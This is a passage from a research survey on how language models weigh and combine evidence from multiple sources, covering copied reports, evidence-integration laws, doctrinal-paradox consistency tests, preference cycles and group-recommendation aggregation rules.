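With independent reports, Luna's error fell from 0.079 to 0.065, even though its answer matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those, the rule's answer was the same as the starting probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna use the reports at all. Whether a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction improves its answers.

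A milder note explained that copies add no information and that the value of other reports from the same source depends on how they arise. This note avoided most of the harm, never raising a model's average error by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less with copies than the strict instruction did.

Telling a model where reports come from can also reduce the weight it gives to legitimate evidence. Shao and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?*, which compared models' answers with the Bayesian answer for several independent sensors. The study then added copies, which should have no effect, and summaries written by a model. Statements about the reports' sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For comparison, one report that is right 65 percent of the time should shift the log-odds by 0.62.

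### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Double counting can also arise outside the model, when software combines the answers of many AI agents. Bara asked a small language model to estimate a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. The revenue implied by the memo differed somewhat from the true revenue, and the model made arithmetic mistakes. A statistical formula then combined up to 32 estimates from the same memo as if they were independent.

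With one estimate, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true revenue in 94 percent of 300 cases. With 32 estimates, they contained it in only 26 percent. The intervals had become much narrower, but the estimates were hardly more accurate. When Bara instead combined 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the formula's intervals contained the true revenue 93 percent of the time.

A second formula allowed for the error in the shared memo but assumed that the model's own mistakes were unrelated from one reading to the next. Its intervals contained the truth in as few as 85 percent of cases. Bara found that the mistakes had a correlation of 0.72, because the same model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. With that correlation, 32 readings provided as much information as about 1.2 independent reports, compared with about 2.8 if the mistakes had been unrelated. Once the formula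 included the correlation, its intervals contained the truth in 94 to 95 percent of cases.

### A law for how models revise their answers

Shao and colleagues gave the models every number they needed. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model already leans towards an answer of its own and a message proposes another. For example, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator reports 137 although the answer is 127. They first measured the probability q(y) that the model gave to each possible answer y without the message, then compared it with the probability p(y) after the message. Across twelve open-weight models, eight subjects and more than ten million trials, they describe the change with the law

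p(y) ∝ q(y)^w · B(y).

The boost B(y) raises the probability of the proposed answer and equals 1 for all other answers. The exponent w is the weight of the model's prior opinion. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1 however reliable the source is, because reliability affects only the boost. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested.

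Giving its own opinion too little weight can change a model's answer. Suppose a model gives 127 a probability of 80 percent and 137 a probability of 20 percent, and the calculator's report should double the odds of 137. Bayes' rule raises 137 to 33 percent, so the model should keep its answer. If the model gives its own opinion a weight w of 0.4, the same report raises 137 to 53 percent, and the model switches. A low weight has the same effect on the model's own opinion as a higher sampling temperature. The measured range of w corresponds to temperatures between about 1.5 and 5.

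The weight models gave a proposed answer depended on the combination of model and subject. It was higher when the answer came from a user than when the same answer came from a tool.

One consequence is that the same source can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose a source is right 60 percent of the time. A strong model is right 80 percent of the time alone, 95 percent after a correct suggestion and 35 percent after a wrong one. Consulting the source lowers its accuracy to 71 percent. A weak model with corresponding figures of 30, 90 and 10 percent improves to 58 percent. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this pattern in their trials. They also found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily if it is a mistake they were already likely to make, so a source that shares a model's errors does more damage than one that makes random errors equally often. (Models also adopted many answers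 that they rejected when asked to check them separately, which is a problem of consistency between tasks.)

### Repeated messages, order and geometric pooling

If the law applies to each message in turn, a second message acts on an opinion that the first has already changed:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(w²) · B₁(y)^w · B₂(y).

The later message has its full effect, while the earlier one and the model's original opinion count for less. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and order makes no difference. Kawada and Kellis found that a second agreeing message added less than the first and that the order of two messages changed the result, both of which the law predicts.

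The law predicts that, starting from an even opinion, three equally strong messages for the same answer count as 1 + w + w² messages, which is between 1.2 and 2.1 for the measured weights. Even an unlimited number of messages would count as no more than 1/(1 − w), which is 1.7 messages if w is 0.4. At that value of w, the model's original opinion keeps only 6 percent of its weight after three messages.

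These totals are the same for copies and for independent messages unless the boost itself changes. Three independent messages should count as three and three copies as one, so a model that followed the law exactly would give independent confirmation too little weight and copies too much. If experiments found that a model discounts copies, the boost for the second message would have to depend on the first message.

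The law closely resembles geometric pooling. A pool that gives the model's opinion weight w and the message weight 1 − w is proportional to

q(y)^w · s(y)^(1−w),

where s is the probability distribution that the message expresses. The second factor can play the role of the boost. But a message such as "the answer is 137" does not state a distribution, so a suitable s exists for any boost that the researchers measure. With w at 0.4 and a boost of 2, for instance, the message would have to make 137 about 3.2 times as likely as any other answer. The fit therefore shows that models discount their own opinion, as geometric pooling does, but not that the weights of memory and message sum to one.

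Messages with explicit probabilities could test which rule a model applies. Suppose a model starts at even odds on a claim and moves to 70 percent, and then an independent source with different evidence also reports 70 percent. Geometric pooling leaves the probability at 70 percent, while Bayes' rule raises it to 84.5 percent. Order complicates the test, because pooling one message at a time gives the latest message the most weight, whereas pooling them all at once with equal weights gives the same result in any order.

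### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

Most real documents don't come with a reliability rating, but readers may know a source's record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree about details such as a location or a schedule. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record.

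Zhang and colleagues do not define a correct choice, but the Bayesian choice is clear if nothing else distinguishes the claims. A record of four out of eight is no better than a coin toss, so a model should always follow the other source, and its choices should shift by 100 points. The last column of the table shows a different test, where the researchers varied whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or one shared observation.

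| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

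All six models could identify the source with the better record, but only some used this information. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol have almost opposite profiles, so even successive models from one company can weight the same evidence differently. A small effect does not always mean that a model ignores a cue. The test records only the model's final choice, which stays the same if another cue outweighs the record in both versions.

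The effect of separate observations also depends on the setting. In a simpler comparison between two speakers who relay one observation and two who relay separate ones, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points instead of 0.7. Qwen3.5 27B came close to the Bayesian pattern in this comparison. Repeating a report shifted its choices by 2 points, a second speaker with the same observation by 6, and a separate observation by 59. In the experiments with fictional tables, by contrast, copies had far more influence than additional sources. Those experiments used different models and different prompts. Zhang and colleagues' prompts stated which observation each report came from.

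Prompts could also make models use information they could already identify. Restating the relevant facts in prose raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5 27B. Organising the facts by source made little further difference, but adding a principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the model identified the better record 87 percent of the time.

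### From stated probabilities to ordinary reading

The near-perfect answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that these models can calculate with stated reliabilities. They provide less evidence about how the models handle ordinary text, where the main difficulty is estimating those reliabilities. Shao and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the exact dependence with a verbal description and withholding the details of how errors arose. On a subset of 998 cases where both models had matched the correct answer every time with full information, Opus matched it in only 319 cases with the vaguer prompt, and Sol in 435. These lower counts don't by themselves indicate poor reasoning, because the prompt no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The models still adjusted to the level of dependence in roughly the right way.

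Even when the evidence is complete, its form can change how much weight a model gives it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of how many came up heads. A Bayesian observer would treat the two as equivalent. If the observer starts with no preference among possible biases and sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 50 percent, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more than the second. The researchers therefore added new tosses and used the size of the change to estimate how many observations the model treated the earlier evidence as equal to.

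Sixty-four tosses should count as 64. Models counted them as 20 to 53 when given the full record and as 9 to 151 when given a summary, depending on the model. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to the correct value than those with 8 billion. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they counted the same tosses as 58 to 67 in either form. This fits the explanation that Haiku and Luna did badly partly because they had little chance to calculate. The difference between the full record and the summary also means that two logically equivalent texts can have different effects, which violates the irrelevance of syntax that belief merging requires.

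Copies of real text also shift models' judgments. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) used passages of evidence about 101 debated claims and compared prompts containing three passages with prompts in which copies brought the total to six. The copies changed the models' judgments by more than the paper's margin for a negligible effect in all eight combinations of model and subject area.

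Software that looks for similar wording does not reliably distinguish copied reports from independent ones. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), which studies duplicated news reports, found that standard similarity measures rate independent reports of an event as almost as similar to the original story as rewrites of that story. Bara found the same weakness in a controlled test. Changing the style of four reports changed the software's estimate of the number of separate sources by 1.4 on average, while changing the true number from one to four changed the estimate by only 0.04.

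The closest test to ordinary expert reading uses published biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 real experimental results and asked for the probability of a related hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. No formula gives the correct weight of each result, but a withheld experiment showed whether the hypothesis was supported, so the researchers could check the models' probabilities against the outcomes across many cases.

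Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their average squared error was not significantly better than that of always answering 50 percent. Models also changed their probabilities by more than the results justified, and the order of the results mattered. Training on similar cases helped considerably. The best version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for the constant answer. When trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, the model still gave probabilities on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were more likely.

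## Tests of consistency across linked questions

If a model answers each linked question using only the support for each answer to that question, its answers should sometimes contradict one another, as the three judges' majorities do. Its answer about liability should also stay the same when only the testimony about obligation and breach changes.

### The three-judge pattern in training data

In the most direct test so far, Betz and Richardson (2022) put the pattern into training data. For *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, they simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranks some of 200 items, as one might rank tennis players by height, and writes short texts in an artificial language, using only comparisons the author accepts. Every author is consistent, but the majority rankings can form a cycle. The researchers trained a small language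 model from scratch on each society's texts, then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in new sentences and recorded the probability the model gave each word.

When most authors had expressed a view on a comparison, the model's probability was close to the share of authors who accepted it. Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints that rule out cycles. Models tended to violate more constraints when their authors' vote shares did, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the idea that the models aggregated each comparison separately, but the correlation leaves about 70 percent of the variation between models unexplained.

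The measure also counts some cases that are not contradictions. Three comparisons that form a cycle cannot all be true, and Betz and Richardson count a violation when the two lowest of their probabilities add up to more than one. One of their examples is 50, 70 and 80 percent, but ten consistent authors could produce these figures if five reject only the first comparison, three only the second and two only the third. The figures are coherent as probabilities, and a linear pool of the ten authors' views would return them.

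Betz and Richardson leave open whether the result also holds for models trained on natural language. No published study appears to have put the three-judge pattern into a prompt and compared a language model's answers on all three questions.

### A test that would settle it

The seven judges' profile suits such a test because it separates most of the candidate rules. Two judges hold (1,1,1), three hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0), with the positions standing for obligation, breach and liability in that order. Every prompt would contain the law and all seven opinions. Researchers would ask the three questions in separate conversations, in one conversation in different orders, and all at once. The last column of the table assumes that the model states its findings in the order p, q, r.

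| Rule | Separate conversations | Order p, q, r | Order r, p, q | Order r, q, p | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition-wise majority | (1,1,0) | same | same | same | same |
| Premise-based | (1,1,1) | same | same | same | same |
| Hamming sum, GMax or most common position | (1,0,0) | same | same | same | same |
| Majority, unless earlier answers settle the question | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
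| Linear pool, temperature near 0 | (1,1,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| Linear pool, temperature 1 | unlawful in 46% of cases | one judge's position | one judge's position | one judge's position | one judge's position |
| First opinion only | first judge's position | same | same | same | same |

The table leaves out the maximum, which has three tied outcomes, and the conclusion-based procedure, which answers only the question about liability.

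The first, fourth and fifth rules can be distinguished only when the linked questions are asked in a single conversation, because in separate conversations the model has no earlier answers to take into account. Under the fourth rule, all seven judges keep their vote on every question that is still open. Under the fifth, a judge who disagrees with an earlier answer drops out, as in greedy decoding.

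At temperature 1, a model answering the three questions separately would say "no" to all of them in about 9 percent of cases, although no judge holds that position. Within one conversation, it should never give that combination, and should give (1,0,0) in 43 percent of runs and each of the other two positions in 29 percent.

To test independence, researchers would keep every judge's view on liability and change only the reasons. Five of the seven judges oppose liability because each finds one condition missing. If all five instead find both conditions missing, support for the obligation falls from five judges to two and support for a breach from four to two, but the vote on liability is still 5 to 2 against. The premise-based verdict on liability changes but the Hamming sum's does not, so the test needs a second pair of profiles. The second pair starts with three judges at (1,1,1), two at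 (1,0,0) and two at (0,1,0).

| Liability verdict under each rule | 2 for, 5 against for one missing condition | 2 for, 5 against for both | 3 for, 4 against for one missing condition | 3 for, 4 against for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition-wise majority | no | no | no | no |
| Premise-based | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hamming sum | no | no | yes | no |
| Linear pool, probability of liability | 29% | 29% | 43% | 43% |

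In the third column, the majority against liability is the narrowest of the three, so the sum reverses it. If a model's verdict changes within either pair and the change persists across repeated runs, the model violates independence. If the verdict changes only within the second pair, the model fits the sum better than the premise-based procedure.

Researchers should shuffle the seven opinions, which can appear in 210 distinguishable orders, to average out any preference for early documents. They should also replace the contract case with an invented one, such as a permit that is valid only if two conditions hold, because a model may have read about the doctrinal paradox during training.

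Collections of real documents might contain very few doctrinal paradoxes to test with. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let an adversary choose how each source tends to judge, with independent noise around those tendencies. Under mild conditions, the highest probability of a paradox that the adversary can achieve is zero, falls exponentially with the number of sources, falls like one over the square root of that number, or stays roughly constant. For example, if each source independently accepts each premise with a probability of 50 percent, the probability of a paradox approaches one in four as the number of sources grows, but at 45 percent it falls towards zero. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing profiles that contain the paradox.

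### Separating aggregation from ordinary error

Models also contradict themselves when no sources disagree. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models changed their answer in only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases when researchers negated the question. Betz and Richardson report that an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. They suggest that aggregation may partly explain such failures, but this contradiction looks like an ordinary error because hardly any source places Paris north of Warsaw.

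The seven-judge test can measure ordinary error directly. If all seven judges hold (1,0,0), every sensible rule returns (1,0,0), so any other answer is a mistake. The type of contradiction also helps distinguish error from proposition-wise majority. Four of the eight possible combinations break the law: (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1). Proposition-wise majority would produce only the first, while a model that guessed at random would give all four equally often.

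Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether models' verdicts on linked questions agree within one reply and across separate conversations, though without conflicting sources. Six models judged whether 500 conversations with AI assistants broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Breaking one rule breaks the ruleset, so a model's overall verdict should match its verdicts on the rules. It almost always did when the model judged every rule and the whole ruleset in one reply. The overall verdict conflicted with verdicts on the same rules in separate conversations in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57.

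Ordinary error could account for part of this increase. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of its separate verdicts, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one false violation in 4 percent of cases with two rules and 68 percent of cases with 57. But chance errors cannot explain the shifts in verdicts on individual rules. Between 65 and 79 percent of rules had a significantly different violation rate when the model saw the full ruleset, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. In one case, an assistant had told a parent to try melatonin for a ten-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it judged the whole ruleset.

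These shifts depend on which questions the model sees together, while independence concerns what the sources claim about other questions. The seven-judge test should therefore use the same opinions in every condition and change only the questions.

Probabilities provide another way to separate error from aggregation, because a linear pool of consistent sources is always coherent. For the seven judges, the pool gives 71 percent for the obligation, 57 for the breach and 29 for liability. Since liability follows from the other two, its probability must be at least 71 + 57 − 100 = 28 percent, using the rounded figures. Suppose a model gives 20 percent. A trader could sell one-dollar bets on the obligation and the breach at the model's prices, 71 and 57 cents, and buy a bet on liability for 20. The trader collects 108 cents and owes at most 100 after any payout from the liability bet, so the profit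 is at least 8 cents.

If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, a bettor can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit against the forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest such profit available against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. A linear pool with fixed weights is coherent if its sources are, so these forecasts do not fit that rule. Either the models made errors or the weights changed from question to question.

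### Preferences that form cycles

Preferences are linked in a similar way, because a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to pick the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person to sacrifice to a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

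The usual explanation for inconsistent answers is random noise around one ranking. If so, when A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. The violations remained significant for every model and task when they held the wording and the order of the options constant.

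They propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, each of them consistent. Voting theory shows how such a mixture could produce cycles. If a model draws one of Condorcet's three rankings at random before each answer, it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each in two-thirds of runs. A linear pool behaves this way at temperature 1. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) also treats a model as a mixture of views, and different contexts as samples from that mixture.

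A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking did, but it does not explain all the cycles. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking had nearly all the weight, but the choices still showed significant violations. Several rankings also need not represent several value systems. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible causes, comparisons along several dimensions and correlated noise, but test neither. Asking for a complete ranking of three items in one reply would help test the mixture explanation, since a model that draws one ranking per reply should produce each ranking about as often as its weight in the mixture predicts.

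### When one answer should constrain another

A model may also fail to use one of its own judgments when it makes another. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles, separately from the arithmetic trials behind their law of evidence integration. Each puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and a solution must make every clause true. A proposed solution is easy to check, even though finding one can be hard. In one task, a user or tool proposed an assignment that broke at least one clause, and the model had to solve the puzzle. In a separate task, the model judged whether the same assignment was valid.

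When they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 percent of the invalid assignments, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73 percent. But when they had to solve the puzzles, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the assignments they had rejected. Qwen3 32B adopted every invalid assignment after rejecting them all. Most puzzles had other solutions, but the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models never offered one.

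A model that always answered "invalid" would score 100 percent, so the rejection rates alone do not prove that the models could check a solution. On a test of individual clauses, which corrects for this, eleven models scored between 67 and 100 percent (guessing gives 50). At least some of them could therefore clearly check. The contradiction between rejecting an assignment and adopting it is real, but it doesn't come from merging several documents, because there was only one outside source. The models' own checks had almost no influence on their answers.

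Retraction studies test whether a conclusion changes when a reason for it disappears. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the user withdraws the priority. When the right choice stayed the same in this way, models were correct in only 46.7 percent of cases, although all of them had answered correctly before the retraction. When the retraction made another candidate the right choice, they were correct in 93.1 percent.

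These answers clearly depend on testimony about a linked question, but often in the wrong way. Many models seem to have dropped the conclusion because one reason for it was lost. Some written explanations excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. The same weakness appeared in two sets of logic problems, where accuracy was about 30 percent in the cases that called for no change. A new claim can also have too little effect on linked claims. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarises a follow-up to Betz and Richardson's experiment, in which a new claim properly affected related ones only after the model had trained on texts it generated itself.

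Consistency among neighbouring facts offers weaker evidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. Misleading context reduced its accuracy on them to 33.8 percent. The researchers then scored each fact by how often models correctly answered the question about it and roughly eight related questions. When other AI agents gave misleading answers or discussed a wrong candidate, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on facts scoring in the top 35 percent and by 28.8 points on those in the bottom 35 percent. Three other models showed similar gaps.

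The score measures knowledge of a topic more than logical consistency, because a model could give wrong answers that are consistent with each other and still score low. The result therefore suggests that a model's answers about well-known topics are harder to change, but it does not show that the model uses the related facts to work out which source is right.

### Whether reasoning restores consistency

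A model that reasons before it answers may take into account how the questions are linked. In the retraction study, a short written explanation raised accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 percent in cases where the answer should stay the same, and barely changed it in other cases. Telling models to reconsider the remaining evidence added only about 3 points on average across four datasets.

Betz and Richardson found a similar benefit when models trained on their own reasoning. Each model wrote texts that drew conclusions from comparisons it already considered likely, and then trained on those texts. In one group of societies, each with 15 authors who strongly disagreed, this self-training reduced the share of violated constraints from about 15 percent to less than 4 percent. More training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement.

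Models given room to reason do not always use it. On scientific versions of Kawada and Kellis's task, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working, although they could write 4,096. Gemma 4 31B was the exception. It adopted wrong answers in 93 percent of cases when it had to answer at once. When it could reason first, it did so in 45 percent of the third of cases with the shortest working and 21 percent of the third with the longest. Because the model chose how much working to write, differences in problem difficulty could explain part of the gap between the thirds.

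In the study by Liao and colleagues, a prompt that required a verdict on each rule made three models less inconsistent and two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, more inconsistent. Models can also list relevant evidence and then give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked models to list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of these cases its own list included evidence on the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts.

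Even when reasoning produces consistent answers, it doesn't determine which judgment to revise. Liao and colleagues trained a Gemma model to make its overall verdicts match its separate verdicts on each rule, which reduced inconsistency from 71 to 38 percent. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would have been equally valid. For the seven judges, both (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) would be consistent.

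A model also cannot use its answers from one conversation when reasoning in another. If it works out a complete verdict from all seven opinions each time, its separate answers will agree as long as it applies the same rule. But if it counts only the votes on the question it is asked, whether breach or liability, its answers will contradict each other even if it reasons carefully in each conversation.

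## Audits with conflicting ratings

When people with conflicting wishes rate the options numerically, researchers can calculate exactly what each aggregation rule would choose and compare that with a model's choice. Reasonable rules can favour different options, and no fact decides between them, whereas in a disagreement about facts one answer is usually right and a good rule tends to find it.

Group recommender systems, which suggest films or restaurants to several people at once, use two standard rules. *Additive aggregation* chooses the option with the highest total rating. *Least misery* chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest. Suppose Ann and Ben rate three restaurants from 0 to 10:

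| Restaurant | Ann | Ben | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The additive rule chooses A, and least misery chooses B. Both rules use the size of the ratings. The Borda count, which preference fine-tuning implies, uses only their order and would leave all three restaurants tied.

The additive rule and least misery also have counterparts in belief merging. If a person's distance from a restaurant is 10 minus their rating, the additive rule minimises the sum of the distances and least misery minimises the maximum. The sum is a majority operator, so the result depends on how many people share the same ratings. If a third person with Ben's ratings joins, the rating totals for A, B and C become 15, 15 and 16, and C wins. Least misery still chooses B, however many such people join. Breaking its ties by the next-lowest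 rating would turn it into GMax, the arbitration operator.

Least misery also depends more on how people use the scale. If Ben adds 3 to all his ratings, his order of preference stays the same and A still has the highest total. But A now has the highest minimum too (6, against 5 for B), so least misery switches to A.

### Small models and long lists

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small open models the ratings of four invented users for 25, 50 or 75 items. They asked each model for the ten best items for the group and an explanation, without naming a rule. They compared the models' lists with the lists produced by four rules, including *most pleasure*, which looks only at an item's highest rating, and *approval voting*, which counts ratings above a threshold. The table shows the average similarity for 50 items, where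 1 is a perfect match and higher-ranked items count more.

| Model | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Random list | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Three models came closest to the additive rule, and Gemma came slightly closer to the most-pleasure rule. The scores are close together partly because the rules rank many of the same items highly. An item with four high ratings ranks highly under all of them, so a small lead for one rule is weak evidence that a model follows it.

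The models' explanations also reveal little about which rule they applied. Most mentioned averaging, which gives the same ranking as adding when everyone has rated everything. Gemma's explanations said it averaged in 74 to 84 percent of cases, but its lists matched the "most pleasure" rule at least as well as averaging. Many explanations also named criteria that nobody had asked for. With 75 items, 75 percent of Llama's explanations mentioned similarity and 64 percent of Mistral's mentioned diversity. The items were identified only by number and had no descriptions, so it is unclear what diversity could have meant.

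Faulty arithmetic may explain some of the mismatch. In a companion study, *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), the same researchers told small models which rule to apply to groups of two, four or eight people with 5 to 50 items. Phi-4 was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings, but all four models became less accurate from 100 ratings onwards. The study that gave models no rule used at least 100 ratings. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 82 percent for most pleasure, 62 percent for the additive rule and 58 percent for least misery. Gemma's lists may therefore resemble most pleasure partly because high numbers are easy to spot.

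On groups with 50 items, three worked examples in the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy from 57 to 85 percent. Grouping the ratings by item, which puts the numbers for each sum side by side, also helped. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53 percent of the time when the prompt grouped them by item and 24 percent when it grouped them by person.

### Three larger models and two rules

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using only ten ratings per prompt, with two people each rating five options. The main test used two sets of 600 profiles in which the additive rule and least misery choose different options. One set used random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The other used film ratings from the MovieLens database, where pairs of users had rated the same five films on a scale from half a star to five stars.

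When Du told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus which rule to apply, the models chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials. Their choices diverged when the prompt named no rule. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the additive rule. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery rule. In the "delegated" prompts, the user explicitly let the model choose how to combine the ratings and asked for a brief explanation.

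| Model | Random ratings | Film ratings | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 55.6 | 79.2 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 26.9 | 52.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 | 86.0 |

In one profile with random ratings, option C had ratings of 1 and 9, and option D had two 4s. When the choice was left to the models, GPT and Qwen recommended C for its higher total, and Claude recommended D for its higher minimum.

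A model that always followed the additive rule would score 100 percent in every column, and one that always followed least misery would score zero. None of the three models consistently followed either rule. GPT comes close to the additive rule on random ratings, but its choices on films are quite different, which a test with only random ratings would have missed.

The drop from 95.5 to 55.6 percent does not by itself rule out a single fixed rule, because a third rule could agree with the additive rule on some profiles and with least misery on others. One such rule, a counterpart of geometric pooling, chooses the option with the highest product of ratings. It selects A for Ann and Ben (27, against 25 for B), as the additive rule does, but D in Du's example (16, against 9 for C), as least misery does. Its percentage in the table would therefore depend on the trade-offs in each set of ratings.

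Changing the prompt but not the ratings provides stronger evidence. Du compared the same profiles with and without delegation, including only those where the model chose one of the two rules' winners both times. On random ratings, delegation lowered GPT's share of additive choices by 13.8 percentage points and raised Claude's by 8.5 and Qwen's by 22.3. On film ratings, it raised Claude's share by 13.1 points and Qwen's by 24.9, with no reliable change in GPT's. No deterministic function of the ratings could produce these shifts. The request for an explanation may have caused some of them, since it appeared only in the delegated prompts.

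Du also tested 250 profiles without stating a rule, either repeating the same abstract prompt or presenting the options as restaurants or travel choices. The next table shows how often the recommendation changed.

| Model | Same prompt again | Restaurants | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

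GPT's and Qwen's recommendations changed 4 to 8 percentage points more often in a new setting than with simple repetition. For Claude, most changes look like ordinary variation between runs. An as-if rule for these models would therefore have to give probabilities instead of a single choice, and at least for GPT and Qwen, those probabilities would have to depend on more than the ratings.

Switching rules may be reasonable, because people's judgments of a rule depend on the group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a small model to predict how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find a recommendation. Their system applied six rules to each group and kept the result with the best predicted score. For 16 groups, it chose the additive rule six times and least misery twice. When 284 people rated the recommendations, the rules' average fairness scores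 did not differ significantly, but the effect of the rule depended strongly on the type of group. In groups split into two camps, people found the system's choices fairer than those of the additive rule. However, the system varied its rule in response to the ratings, while GPT and Qwen also varied theirs depending on whether the options were restaurants.

### When models ask first

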